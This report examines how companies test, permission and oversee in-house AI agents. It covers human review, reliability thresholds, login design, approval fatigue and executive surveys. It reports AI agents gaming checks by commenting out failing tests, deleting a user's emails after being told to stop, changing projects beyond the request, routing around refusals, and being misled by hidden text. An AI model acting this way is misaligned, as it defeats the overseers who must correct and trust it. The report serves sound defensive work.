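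Every interviewed team that used a model as a grader combined it with human review, according to Pan and colleagues. Experts typically reviewed all the answers in which the grader had low confidence and a random selection of the rest. The random selection can catch mistakes the grader made with high confidence.

A random sample may contain too few errors to be useful. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. It is better to collect known errors, test the reviewers or the grader on those, and adjust the final figures for how rare such errors really are.

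The team then tests the agent in read-only mode. The invoice agent reads the live mailbox and ledger and records the payment it would request, but it can't submit anything. Clerks process the invoices as usual, and the team compares the two sets of decisions. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that always works in read-only mode. It diagnoses system failures and writes reports for engineers, but never changes the live system.

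A trial has to be long enough to reveal rare but serious errors. If an agent handles 1,000 invoices without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 25,000 invoices a year, that would mean up to about 75 serious errors.

If the trial goes well, the company can let the agent do more. Jarmak recommends widening its authority one class of action at a time and not counting success in one class as evidence that the agent is ready for another. For example, a good record on routine invoices would not justify letting the agent issue refunds.

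The team has to repeat the tests when the model changes. A newer model is usually more capable, but Pan and colleagues found that an upgrade can break an agent whose instructions and tests fit the old model's behavior. One team kept old models running beside the new ones for this reason. The team should compare results case by case, because two models could each get 190 of the manufacturer's 200 test invoices right while the new one misses duplicates that the old one caught.

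OpenAI keeps running its test questions after release so that it can catch a drop in quality before many employees rely on bad answers. The manufacturer could do the same and also count how often clerks reject a payment. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because a supplier may take weeks to report a missing payment. Pan and colleagues note a similar delay for AI agents used in insurance, where the real feedback comes late, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

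Most of the interviewed teams skipped much of the early work. Fifteen had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with known right answers) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and trials comparing versions. These methods can catch mistakes, but often only after the agent has made them on real work. They also make it hard to tell whether a new model is better or worse than the old one.

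### How much human review an agent needs

A company can't tell from a test score how many of an agent's results people should check. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to work this out. Most of them are researchers at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment.

In the version they tested, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, the company accepts the result. Otherwise a person reviews it. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

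reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases) + (share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers)

Raising the threshold sends more cases to reviewers, which costs more but usually leaves fewer errors. READY looks for the cheapest threshold that meets the company's reliability target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 audits of hospital records. One type of audit checked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each system's threshold, then tested it unchanged on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower end of its 95% confidence bound met the target of 76% reliability. The researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time.

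Two of the systems were almost equally accurate without help. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% of cases right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day, the estimates work out like this:

| Per 1,000 cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases people review | 392 | 296 |
| Cases accepted without review | 608 | 704 |
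| Errors among accepted cases | about 133 | about 114 |
| Errors left after review | about 39 | about 30 |
| Cases right in the end | about 828 | about 856 |

Choosing Sonnet 5 over GPT-5.4 would save 96 reviews a day. If each took ten minutes, that would be 16 hours of work, or about two full-time reviewers. The saving comes mainly from Sonnet 5's stated confidence, which was a better guide to whether it was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half.

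The table also shows that a model can qualify and still let through many errors. Sonnet 5 passed, but it would let through about 114 unreviewed errors a day. A 76% target may suit a first pass through difficult medical records, but no finance department would accept it for payments.

A stricter accuracy target quickly reduces how much human review the systems save. At a target of 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. No system could exceed 90% accuracy, because the reviewers themselves were assumed to be 90% accurate. A company may therefore improve reliability more by hiring better reviewers or giving them more time than by switching models.

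The assumption about reviewers is the weakest part of the study, since nobody reviewed the cases that the systems sent on. Those cases are probably harder than average, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer may simply agree with it. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that Sonnet 5 would qualify if reviewers were right at least 67.7% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. A company using READY should measure its own reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming a figure.

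The percentages also depend on how finely a system states its confidence. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was a better guide to whether it was right. Yet Qwen's review rate was 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold available for Qwen was much stricter than the target required. Chatrath and colleagues therefore advise comparing systems across a range of targets. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 is good evidence that systems with similar scores can need different amounts of review, but the figure of 96 reviews a day should not be treated as fixed.

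GLM-5.2 seemed to need review on only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability on the held-out cases was 76.2%, just over the target, so a team that looked only at the average would have deployed it. But the lower bound was 72.5%, which was below the target, so it failed.

The manufacturer would have to adapt the method for the invoice agent. The basic formula counts every error equally, so paying €48 twice is as bad as paying €48,000 twice. READY lets a company add a separate limit on severe losses. The basic formula also works only if people review the agent's work after it has finished and before anything takes effect. When people can step in while the agent is working, their actions change what it does next, so the team has to rerun the agent under each review policy.

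An agent's qualification applies only to the setup that the team tested. If the company changes its target or its estimate of reviewers' performance, it can recalculate from saved results. If it changes the definition of a correct answer, it can regrade the saved runs, as long as they contain enough detail. If it changes the model, the tools or the kind of work, it has to run the agent again. For example, a manufacturer that qualified its agent on German invoices has to test it again when it adds Polish ones.

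### What companies publish about their own agents

Some companies have publicly described their in-house agents. They chose which agents to write about, and they rarely report failures on engineering blogs that they also use to advertise jobs. These accounts show what a skilled team can do, but they are weak evidence of how well most companies test.

| Agent | Who or what checks it | What the company measured | What it leaves out |
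|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's data agent | Expert-written queries and a model grader, then the employee who asked | Whether answers match the experts' results | The scores, the error rate and the number of test questions |
| Stripe's coding agents | Automated tests, then engineers | Merged code changes per week | The share that engineers reject and the defects found later |
| Spotify's coding agent | Automated checks, formerly a model judge, then engineers | Merged changes and how often the judge blocked one | How often the judge was right and the defects found later |

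None of these accounts mentions testing by anyone outside the company.

Xu and colleagues' account of OpenAI's agent is the most detailed about testing. The agent covers 70,000 datasets, and VentureBeat reported that almost every team in the company uses it. Xu and colleagues explain that common mistakes in combining tables can silently produce wrong results. They give employees a summary of the agent's assumptions and a link to the underlying data, and the agent can query only tables that the employee already has permission to see. But they publish no accuracy figure, so readers can't tell how often the tests find errors. OpenAI also sells the tools it used to build and test the agent, which gives it a reason to present them favorably.

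The agent's memory is harder to test. The agent can save a correction from one employee and use it to answer others. This is convenient, but a wrong correction can spread without anyone changing the model or the instructions. Xu and colleagues don't say whether anyone checks shared corrections before the agent uses them.

Stripe, a payments company, calls its coding agents minions. An engineer describes a task, often in a chat message, and the agent works alone until it has prepared a pull request, a proposed code change for others to review. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* reports over 1,300 merged pull requests a week with no human-written code. Each agent works on a separate machine without access to real customer data or live services, so Stripe lets it act without asking for confirmation.

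Stripe has more than three million automated tests and runs the relevant ones on each change. If some fail, the agent gets one chance to fix them, and after a second round of tests the work goes back to the engineer who started the task. The first part of Stripe's *Minions* adds that this engineer asks another to review the change. The arrangement is strong on paper, but *Minions* doesn't show how often it works, such as how many changes reviewers reject or how many cause trouble later. The number of merged changes measures output, and it would also rise if reviewers became careless.

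Unattended agents also do only a small part of the AI-assisted work at Stripe. Stripe's *Developer keynote* reports over 1,000 pull requests a week from minions, its unattended agents, and over 57,000 other AI-assisted pull requests in March, or roughly 13,000 a week.

Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) lists three ways its agent can fail: it produces no change, it produces a change that fails the automated tests, or it produces a change that passes the tests but does the wrong thing. Spotify considers the last the most serious because such errors are hard to spot when the agent is changing thousands of pieces of software.

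Spotify added a model as a judge to compare each of its agent's changes with the original request. The judge blocked about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, so about one session in eight stayed blocked. Spotify said it had not yet tested the judge, so nobody outside the company could know how many of the blocked changes were bad.

Three months later, Spotify had removed the judge. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that Spotify engineers told the March 2026 conference it had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. As models improved, they found that checks written into the agent's instructions were enough. They may be right, but they gave no error rates from before and after the change. They also described agents that had commented out failing tests to get a change through, which is a reason to keep some checks where the agent can't influence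 them. Spotify still builds and tests each change separately before opening a pull request.

Uber and Ramp have released figures that are even weaker evidence of quality. Uber says it built uReview, an AI code reviewer, because human reviewers had too much AI-assisted code to check. AI Engineer reports that uReview writes around 25,000 comments a week and that developers address 67% of them. Developers may address a comment because it is right or because doing so is quicker than disputing it, and AI Engineer notes that Uber claims better quality without defining how to measure it. Uber also has a coding agent that makes roughly 1,800 code changes a week, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which adds that Uber is still working on adding evaluation metrics to its internal register of tools. The figure for Ramp, a finance software company, measures adoption. InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal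 Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests* (2026) reports that an in-house agent accounts for about 30% of merged pull requests in Ramp's main repositories.

Apart from OpenAI's data agent, all of these agents write or review code. Pan and colleagues point out that coding is unusual because a team can check much of the work by running the code. The manufacturer has no equivalent of the three million tests for its invoices, so its clerks have to supply the right answers themselves. The published accounts therefore make testing look easier than it will be for most in-house agents.

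Even with good automated tests, these companies depend on people to approve the final change, and the number of changes is growing fast. Spotify's agent used to take three months to reach 1,000 merged pull requests and now takes ten days. Spotify's engineers told a conference that review had become the bottleneck. InfoQ reports that one of their solutions is to let the engineer in charge of a large migration approve their own pull requests. This saves time, but it means no second person reads the change, and Spotify's most serious type of error is the type automated tests don't catch.

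## How agents' permissions are set and how well human approval works

Testing won't catch every mistake, so a company also needs controls that work while the agent is running. It can restrict what the agent's login allows and require a person to approve certain actions. Restrictions are dependable, but they treat sensible and foolish payments of the same size alike. A person can sometimes tell the difference, but the evidence on how often people do is discouraging.

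### Whose login the agent uses

An agent needs a login before it can open a mailbox or a ledger. It can use an employee's login, share a service account with other programs, or have its own identity.

| Login | What the agent can reach | Whose name is in the records | How the company cuts the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's | Whatever the employee can reach | The employee's | Closing the login, which may lock the employee out too |
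| A shared service account | Whatever any program on the account needs | The account's, with no sign of which program acted | Changing the key, which stops every program on the account |
| The agent's own identity | Whatever the company grants this agent | The agent's | Switching off this one identity |

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use an employee's login, since the developer already has one. But an invoice agent running under an accounts clerk's login could approve its own payment requests, because the clerk can approve payments. If the clerk left the company, the agent would stop working unless somebody kept the former employee's login open. Broad borrowed access can also cause damage without an attacker, as in an Amazon outage that involved an agent with an engineer's broad permissions.

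According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, borrowed logins also make it hard to tell who wrote a piece of code, because login systems currently can't distinguish people from the agents acting for them. It recommends composite identities, which would tie an agent's actions to both the agent and the person behind it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal keys when companies share them between agents or never change them.

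Giving an agent its own identity is usually the best choice, but it isn't enough when the agent takes requests from many people. Suppose a human resources agent can read every salary because managers use it for budgeting. If a junior employee asks it what a colleague earns, the payroll system receives a request from an authorised agent and returns the salary. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. To prevent it, the payroll system should release a salary only if both the agent and the person asking are authorised to see it. For an agent that doesn't take requests this way, such as the invoice agent, its own identity is enough.

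Companies have little finished guidance on how to build these controls. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts over 600 formal responses to NIST's February proposal. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still collecting comments in November, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence".

### Narrowing what the login allows

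Least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs, is tedious to carry out because somebody has to find out what that access is. For an agent that processes invoices, one method is to start with no access, run test invoices, and add a right only when a legitimate step fails without it. Many companies start with broad access instead. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the examples of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

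An allow-list blocks actions that nobody anticipated, which a list of forbidden actions would let through. But allow-lists go out of date. If the manufacturer dropped a supplier two years ago and never removed its bank account from the list, the agent can still request payments to that account.

A short-lived credential is a digital key that expires after minutes or hours. If an attacker copies an invoice agent's key at 9:00 and the key expires at 9:15, the attacker has 15 minutes to use it. Short-lived credentials don't protect against hidden text that misleads the agent while its own key is valid.

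The invoice agent can't be entirely read-only, because it has to submit payment requests. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests splitting such an agent into a "Reader" component that handles incoming material and an "Actuator" that takes the actions. Here the Reader would open suppliers' PDFs.

Sandboxes work best for this kind of narrow job. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls them safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The part of the invoice agent that reads PDFs could run in a sandbox because it needs only the file, though the whole agent couldn't.

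The payment system needs daily and per-supplier spending limits as well as a limit on each payment. With only a €10,000 limit per payment, a misled agent that handles 100 invoices a day could request €1 million in a day. Without a limit per supplier, an attacker could split a false claim for €24,000 into three invoices for €8,000 each.

### One payment through the checks

The manufacturer's limits for the invoice agent might look like this:

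| Action | Outcome | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Allowed | The mail system, which opens no other mailbox to the agent |
| Look up suppliers, orders and deliveries | Allowed | Read-only rights in the ledger |
| Submit a payment request to an account on file | Allowed | The payment system |
| Pay up to €10,000 | A clerk must approve | The payment system |
| Pay more than €10,000, or pay a new supplier for the first time | A clerk and the head of accounts payable must approve | The payment system |
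| Request more than €400,000 in a day | Blocked | The payment system |
| Pay an account that is not on file | Blocked | The allow-list |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Blocked | The ledger, where the agent has no right to edit |
| Approve a payment | Blocked | The payment system, which accepts approvals only from staff logins |
| Change its own permissions or edit the log | Blocked | The identity system and the log's storage |

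A packaging supplier emails an invoice for €6,300. The agent handles it like the bearings invoice, but with tighter controls. The agent's key lasts only 15 minutes, and a sandboxed component opens the PDF. When the agent submits the payment request, the payment system adds €6,300 to the day's running total and holds the request for a clerk. After the clerk approves it, the payment system releases the money under its own login, so the agent never has a key that can move money.

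If hidden text got through and the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details first, the ledger would block the change and record the attempt. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that unexpected behaviour automatically reduce an agent's permissions. In this case, the company could suspend the agent's right to submit requests until someone had looked at the invoice.

### Enforced limits and instructions

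An instruction works only if the model follows it, unlike the limits in the table. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and continued when the researcher told it to stop. If the mail system had required a person to click before each deletion, the agent could have requested deletions but not carried them out itself.

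Instructions are still useful because they can cover things that no payment system can define, such as an invoice whose wording seems odd, and because an agent that follows them runs into the enforced limits less often.

An agent can also stay within its enforced limits and still do something the user didn't want. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Its permissions allowed this, and the developer could have prevented it only by narrowing the agent's access or checking its work.

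A company can add a second model to judge what each action means, but this is less dependable than a fixed rule, such as a payment system's comparison of two account numbers. Yan built a system that uses a model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that people can write rules about them in plain language. In a simulation of rules that banned a whole category, the system failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Yan considers it too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

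### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They found four forms of oversight. Developers set limits and standing instructions in advance (a priori control), worked out a plan with the agent (co-planning), watched it work (real-time monitoring), and checked the result (post hoc review).

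Approving actions one at a time most resembles real-time monitoring, which these developers rarely did. They mostly gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they could wait for the result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do, and the group had generous budgets and good tools, so oversight is probably worse elsewhere.

Even when reviewing the work afterwards, developers often assumed that the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed the rest. They also tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The manufacturer would have the same problem if a clerk who didn't know Polish tax rules accepted the agent's answers about Polish invoices without checking them.

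Salerno and colleagues looked more directly at how practitioners decide on requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| I read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| I skim them | 33.6% |
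| I approve by default | 20.6% |
| I have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| I check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| I check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| I would never grant access to sensitive data | 61.7% |

People's decisions about what to let an agent do depended mostly on how much harm an action could cause and whether it suited the task. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, and 82.2% were more willing to grant access when the agent worked in an isolated environment. Deleting a file worried people less if they had a backup. These rules are sensible, but people don't always follow them under pressure. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they tested whether the agent's code worked but decided not to read any of it.

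Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. Another interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that an agent stopped asking after several refusals but continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Agents often look for another way when something blocks them, which helps if the first way was only inconvenient. But if a clerk rejects an €8,000 payment as fraudulent, the agent shouldn't be able to resubmit it as two payments of €4,000. The payment system should block the invoice as well as the request.

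Salerno and colleagues recruited respondents through their own contacts and social media, and people usually overestimate how careful they are. The survey is better evidence of what practitioners think they should check than of what they actually check.

### How often people approve

Usage data suggest that users approve almost every request an agent makes. Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Many users had also turned the requests off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

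A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. A better test is how reviewers respond to requests they should refuse.

In a test Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative to human approval. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, but the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

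Yan's experiment is the closest to ordinary office work. Yan recruited 113 people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks and included reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

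One group had to approve every action. In a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model chooses what to ask | Own rules |
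|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
| Overreach requests approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Overreach actions stopped | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Across all three groups, participants approved 371 of the 745 overreach requests they saw, or about half. Only the third group, which set its own rules, approved most of them. This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, so it mostly put off the decision. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group.

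The third group's 67% may be partly due to which participants still received requests. Participants who had chosen "never" for private data, for example, received no requests about it, so more permissive participants made those decisions. But this can't explain why the group stopped less overreach in total, because the total includes everything its "never" rules blocked. Only the gap with the first group remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

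Some of these approvals were reasonable. The overreach that participants approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and when they had to approve every action, they spent only about eight seconds on each. A bigger concern for companies is that all three groups reported a strong sense of control, including the one that stopped only 40% of the overreach.

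### When to ask

An agent that asks for approval after every step wastes its user's time, but one that asks only at the end may have built everything on an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of checks as a scheduling problem. In its model, a user checks the work at a set point. If something is wrong, the user looks for the first bad step and corrects it, and the agent redoes the steps that follow.

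For each possible gap between checks, the model adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and fixing errors and repeating steps, which depends on how likely each step is to fail. It then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time. In one example, the five steps have success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and every check, diagnosis and repeated step takes the same amount of time. The best schedule has checks after step 2, after step 3 and at the end.

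Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with one check at the end to 229 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. Almost all of the reduction came from tasks where the error came early, which took about 29% less time with the checks. The checks cut the time by about 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late.

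The experiment measured time and preference, so it can't show whether the checks would stop an attack. In the model, late errors take little work to fix because the agent has little left to redo. But in a payment, a mistake at the last step costs the most, and a check afterwards is too late. The invoice agent therefore needs approval just before the money moves, however reliable the final step is. Intermediate checks would be more useful for a longer job, such as closing the month's accounts, where a clerk could confirm that the agent had matched the bank statements correctly before it spent an hour on the rest.

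### Whether approval is worth keeping

The best argument for human approval is that people know things no system records. A clerk may have heard that the warehouse sent yesterday's delivery back, or that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. Approval also stops some bad actions even when people are careless. The weakest group in Yan's experiment still stopped 40% of the overreach, and people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

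Human approval adds protection only if the company doesn't relax its other controls in return. A manager who thinks a person checks everything has less reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow, and may blame the approver when something goes wrong. A company should set an agent's permissions as if the approver will sometimes approve the worst request the agent could make.

Defenders of approval reply that companies ask for it too often and about the wrong things. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. People do seem to use judgement when they review plans, although they may reject many as a matter of taste. The agent also may not follow a plan they approve.

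With fewer requests, clerks could also spend more time on each. At 100 invoices a day and two minutes each, the manufacturer's clerks spend 200 minutes on approvals. If they closely reviewed only the 15 largest or strangest, they could spend about 13 minutes on each in the same total time. But the payment system would then have to catch every error in the other 85, and Singapore's guidance says a person should approve irreversible payments. A reasonable compromise is for software to compare routine invoices with their orders and show any exceptions separately, so that a clerk can approve the rest as a batch.

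Yan's results are a reason not to expect too much from filtering out routine requests. The group whose model did this received 10 requests instead of 18, and seven of the 10 were overreach. It still approved a slightly larger share of the overreaching requests than the group that saw everything. The session was too short to show much fatigue, so filtering might help more over a full working day, but people who don't know which requests to refuse won't start refusing them just because they see fewer.

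Human approval may work better when the approver has better information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes four kinds of approval screen. The first leaves out the details of the action. The second includes them, the third adds the relevant policy and a log of earlier actions, and the fourth also explains what the actions add up to. If an attacker splits a €24,000 claim into three invoices, the first screen would show the clerk only a request to approve a payment. The fourth could show that this is the third payment to the same supplier in a week and that the three together exceed the order.

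Making actions reversible reduces the need for approval. Yan suggests giving users a short countdown to cancel actions that can be undone. Salerno and colleagues want approval requests to show whether an action can be undone and how. The manufacturer can't reliably get money back from a fraudster, but it can hold the day's approved payments until 16:00 before sending them to the bank. This gives the clerk, or a colleague who notices a problem, a few hours to cancel, though it only helps if somebody checks the payments again before then.

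If two human reviewers each caught 13.6% of dangerous requests independently, together they would catch about 25%. The actual share could be lower, because each may check less carefully knowing that the other is also checking.

In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer did much better than the human testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The inattentive testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

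Anthropic reported in March that its automated reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the missed cases, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A company that builds its own reviewer should also withhold the agent's explanations from it.

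Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against its newer models with the automated reviewer switched on. Simon Willison, an independent developer who predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, would "love to believe" that Anthropic has solved the problem. The test is limited evidence that the reviewer helps, because the same models without it resisted all but 0.09% of attacks on average. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so attacks could still succeed in a few per cent of similar scenarios.

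Anthropic made automated review the default for many Claude Code customers in August, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approve high-risk ones. For the manufacturer, that would mean checking every payment request automatically and having a clerk closely review only those that are large, unusual or new.

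### From coding agents to other work

Salerno, Dhanorkar and Anthropic all studied people who use coding agents. Yan and Zhou studied other tasks, but in simulations.

The accounts clerk has some advantages in reviewing requests. Checking payments is the clerk's job, whereas a permission request interrupts a programmer's other work. The clerk can also compare each request with a purchase order, while a programmer may have to work out what an unfamiliar command would do. And unlike a paid tester, the clerk would have to explain a missing €6,300.

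Other differences make approval at the manufacturer riskier. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, and automated tests catch some of the mistakes they miss, but a payment is much harder to reverse. Invoices also look alike, and anyone who reviews 100 similar requests a day is likely to pay less attention to each. For a hiring agent, the reviewer may have nothing reliable to compare with the agent's ranking, and rejected candidates rarely get the chance to prove the ranking wrong.

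The percentages from coding shouldn't be applied to finance or hiring. But attention probably declines with repetition in those fields too, because the decline comes from how people react to a long run of harmless requests. Salerno and colleagues point to the same effect in older research on security warnings.

To measure how often its own clerks catch bad payment requests, the manufacturer could add five false ones a month to their queue, with wrong amounts or missing deliveries, and have the payment system discard any they approve. If the clerks caught 45 of the 60 in a year, their detection rate would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The company should tell the clerks about the tests, and spread the false requests across the day to see whether the clerks miss more in the last hour than in the first.

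## What surveys of executives and security staff report

Few companies publish tests of their controls, so most figures on how well companies manage their agents come from surveys in which executives and security staff describe their own employers. The most carefully run of these surveys has only two questions on AI. Most of the surveys that cover agents in detail come from companies that sell security products or advice.

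### The British government's survey

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commission a yearly survey on cyber security. For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by phone.

Ipsos picked businesses at random from a commercial database and asked each for the senior person most responsible for cyber security. It then weighted the answers to match the mix of sizes, sectors and regions among UK businesses. DSIT reports a low response rate of 7%, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible phone numbers. Firms that agree to a 24-minute interview about cyber security may well care more about it than firms that refuse.

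Interviewers asked organisations which statement best described their use of AI tools, at any level and for any task. Among businesses, 21% had adopted some, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Interviewers asked only these 31% whether they had specific cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks from using AI. Of these, 24% said they did, 38% said they did not but might within 12 months, and 31% said they did not and had no plans to introduce any.

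The 24% is a share of a group in which about a third of businesses hadn't finished adopting any AI, so it is not the share among businesses that use AI. That share could be at most about 35% (24% × 31 ÷ 21), if every business with such practices already used AI. Among all UK businesses, the share is about 7%.

The figure also covers much more than agents. Interviewers could explain that the question included ChatGPT and Copilot, and that it covered both off-the-shelf tools and those the organisation was developing itself. A firm could answer yes because of one line in its staff handbook. Of UK businesses with employees, 81% have fewer than ten of them, so the result mostly describes firms much smaller than the manufacturer with the invoice agent. DSIT has no product to sell, though, so its survey is a useful check on the others.

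### The industry surveys

Consulting firms generally stand to gain when companies worry about AI. EY (2026) published a survey in September, and *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives its main figures. Deloitte published one in January. IBM (2026), which sells AI software as well as advice, hired the research company Censuswide for its survey, and *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) gives details of the sample.

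Other survey sponsors sell a more specific remedy. *Global CISO Insights 2026* comes from Okta, which sells software for managing logins. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the survey behind Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey that Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, ran for Cequence Security.

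The trade site Help Net Security reported on two more surveys. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers and quotes an executive at Illumio, which sells software that limits what systems can connect to. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a survey of 3,600 managers by the research company Vanson Bourne and quotes the head of Avanade, an IT consultancy.

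| Survey | Sample | Date | Question, as reported | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October survey (Zorz) | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Reported 22 October 2026 | Did you have an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year? | 75% |
| EY | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | Published 15 September 2026 | Do you have a formal AI governance policy? | 98% |
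| IBM and Censuswide | 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | 14–24 September 2026 | Did an AI-related incident reach your board or top executives in the past year? | 80% |
| Vanson Bourne (Pogorelec) | 3,600 managers at companies with revenue over $500 million | Reported 6 November 2026 | Do you need a better way to approve, monitor and control AI? | 87% |
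| EMA for Cequence (Mascellino) | 202 technology and security leaders | Reported 1 September 2026 | Have your agents acted outside their intended scope? | 65% |
| Deloitte | 3,235 IT and business leaders involved in AI programmes, in 24 countries | Published January 2026 | Do you have a mature governance model for agents? | 21% |
| Okta | 306 security executives in six countries | Completed June 2026 | Are you confident you can identify all your agents? | 47% |
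| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Published 16 April 2026 | Have your agents exceeded their intended permissions? | 53% |

None of these results separates in-house agents from bought ones. Okta mentions agents that companies' own teams build, but counts them with the rest. Vanson Bourne's question covers five kinds of AI, from chatbots to process automation, not just agents.

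IBM's finding that 80% of respondents saw an AI incident reach the top of their organisation isn't limited to agents either. Only 35% of respondents ran agents in production, so at least 45% of all respondents saw such an incident at an organisation with no agents in production.

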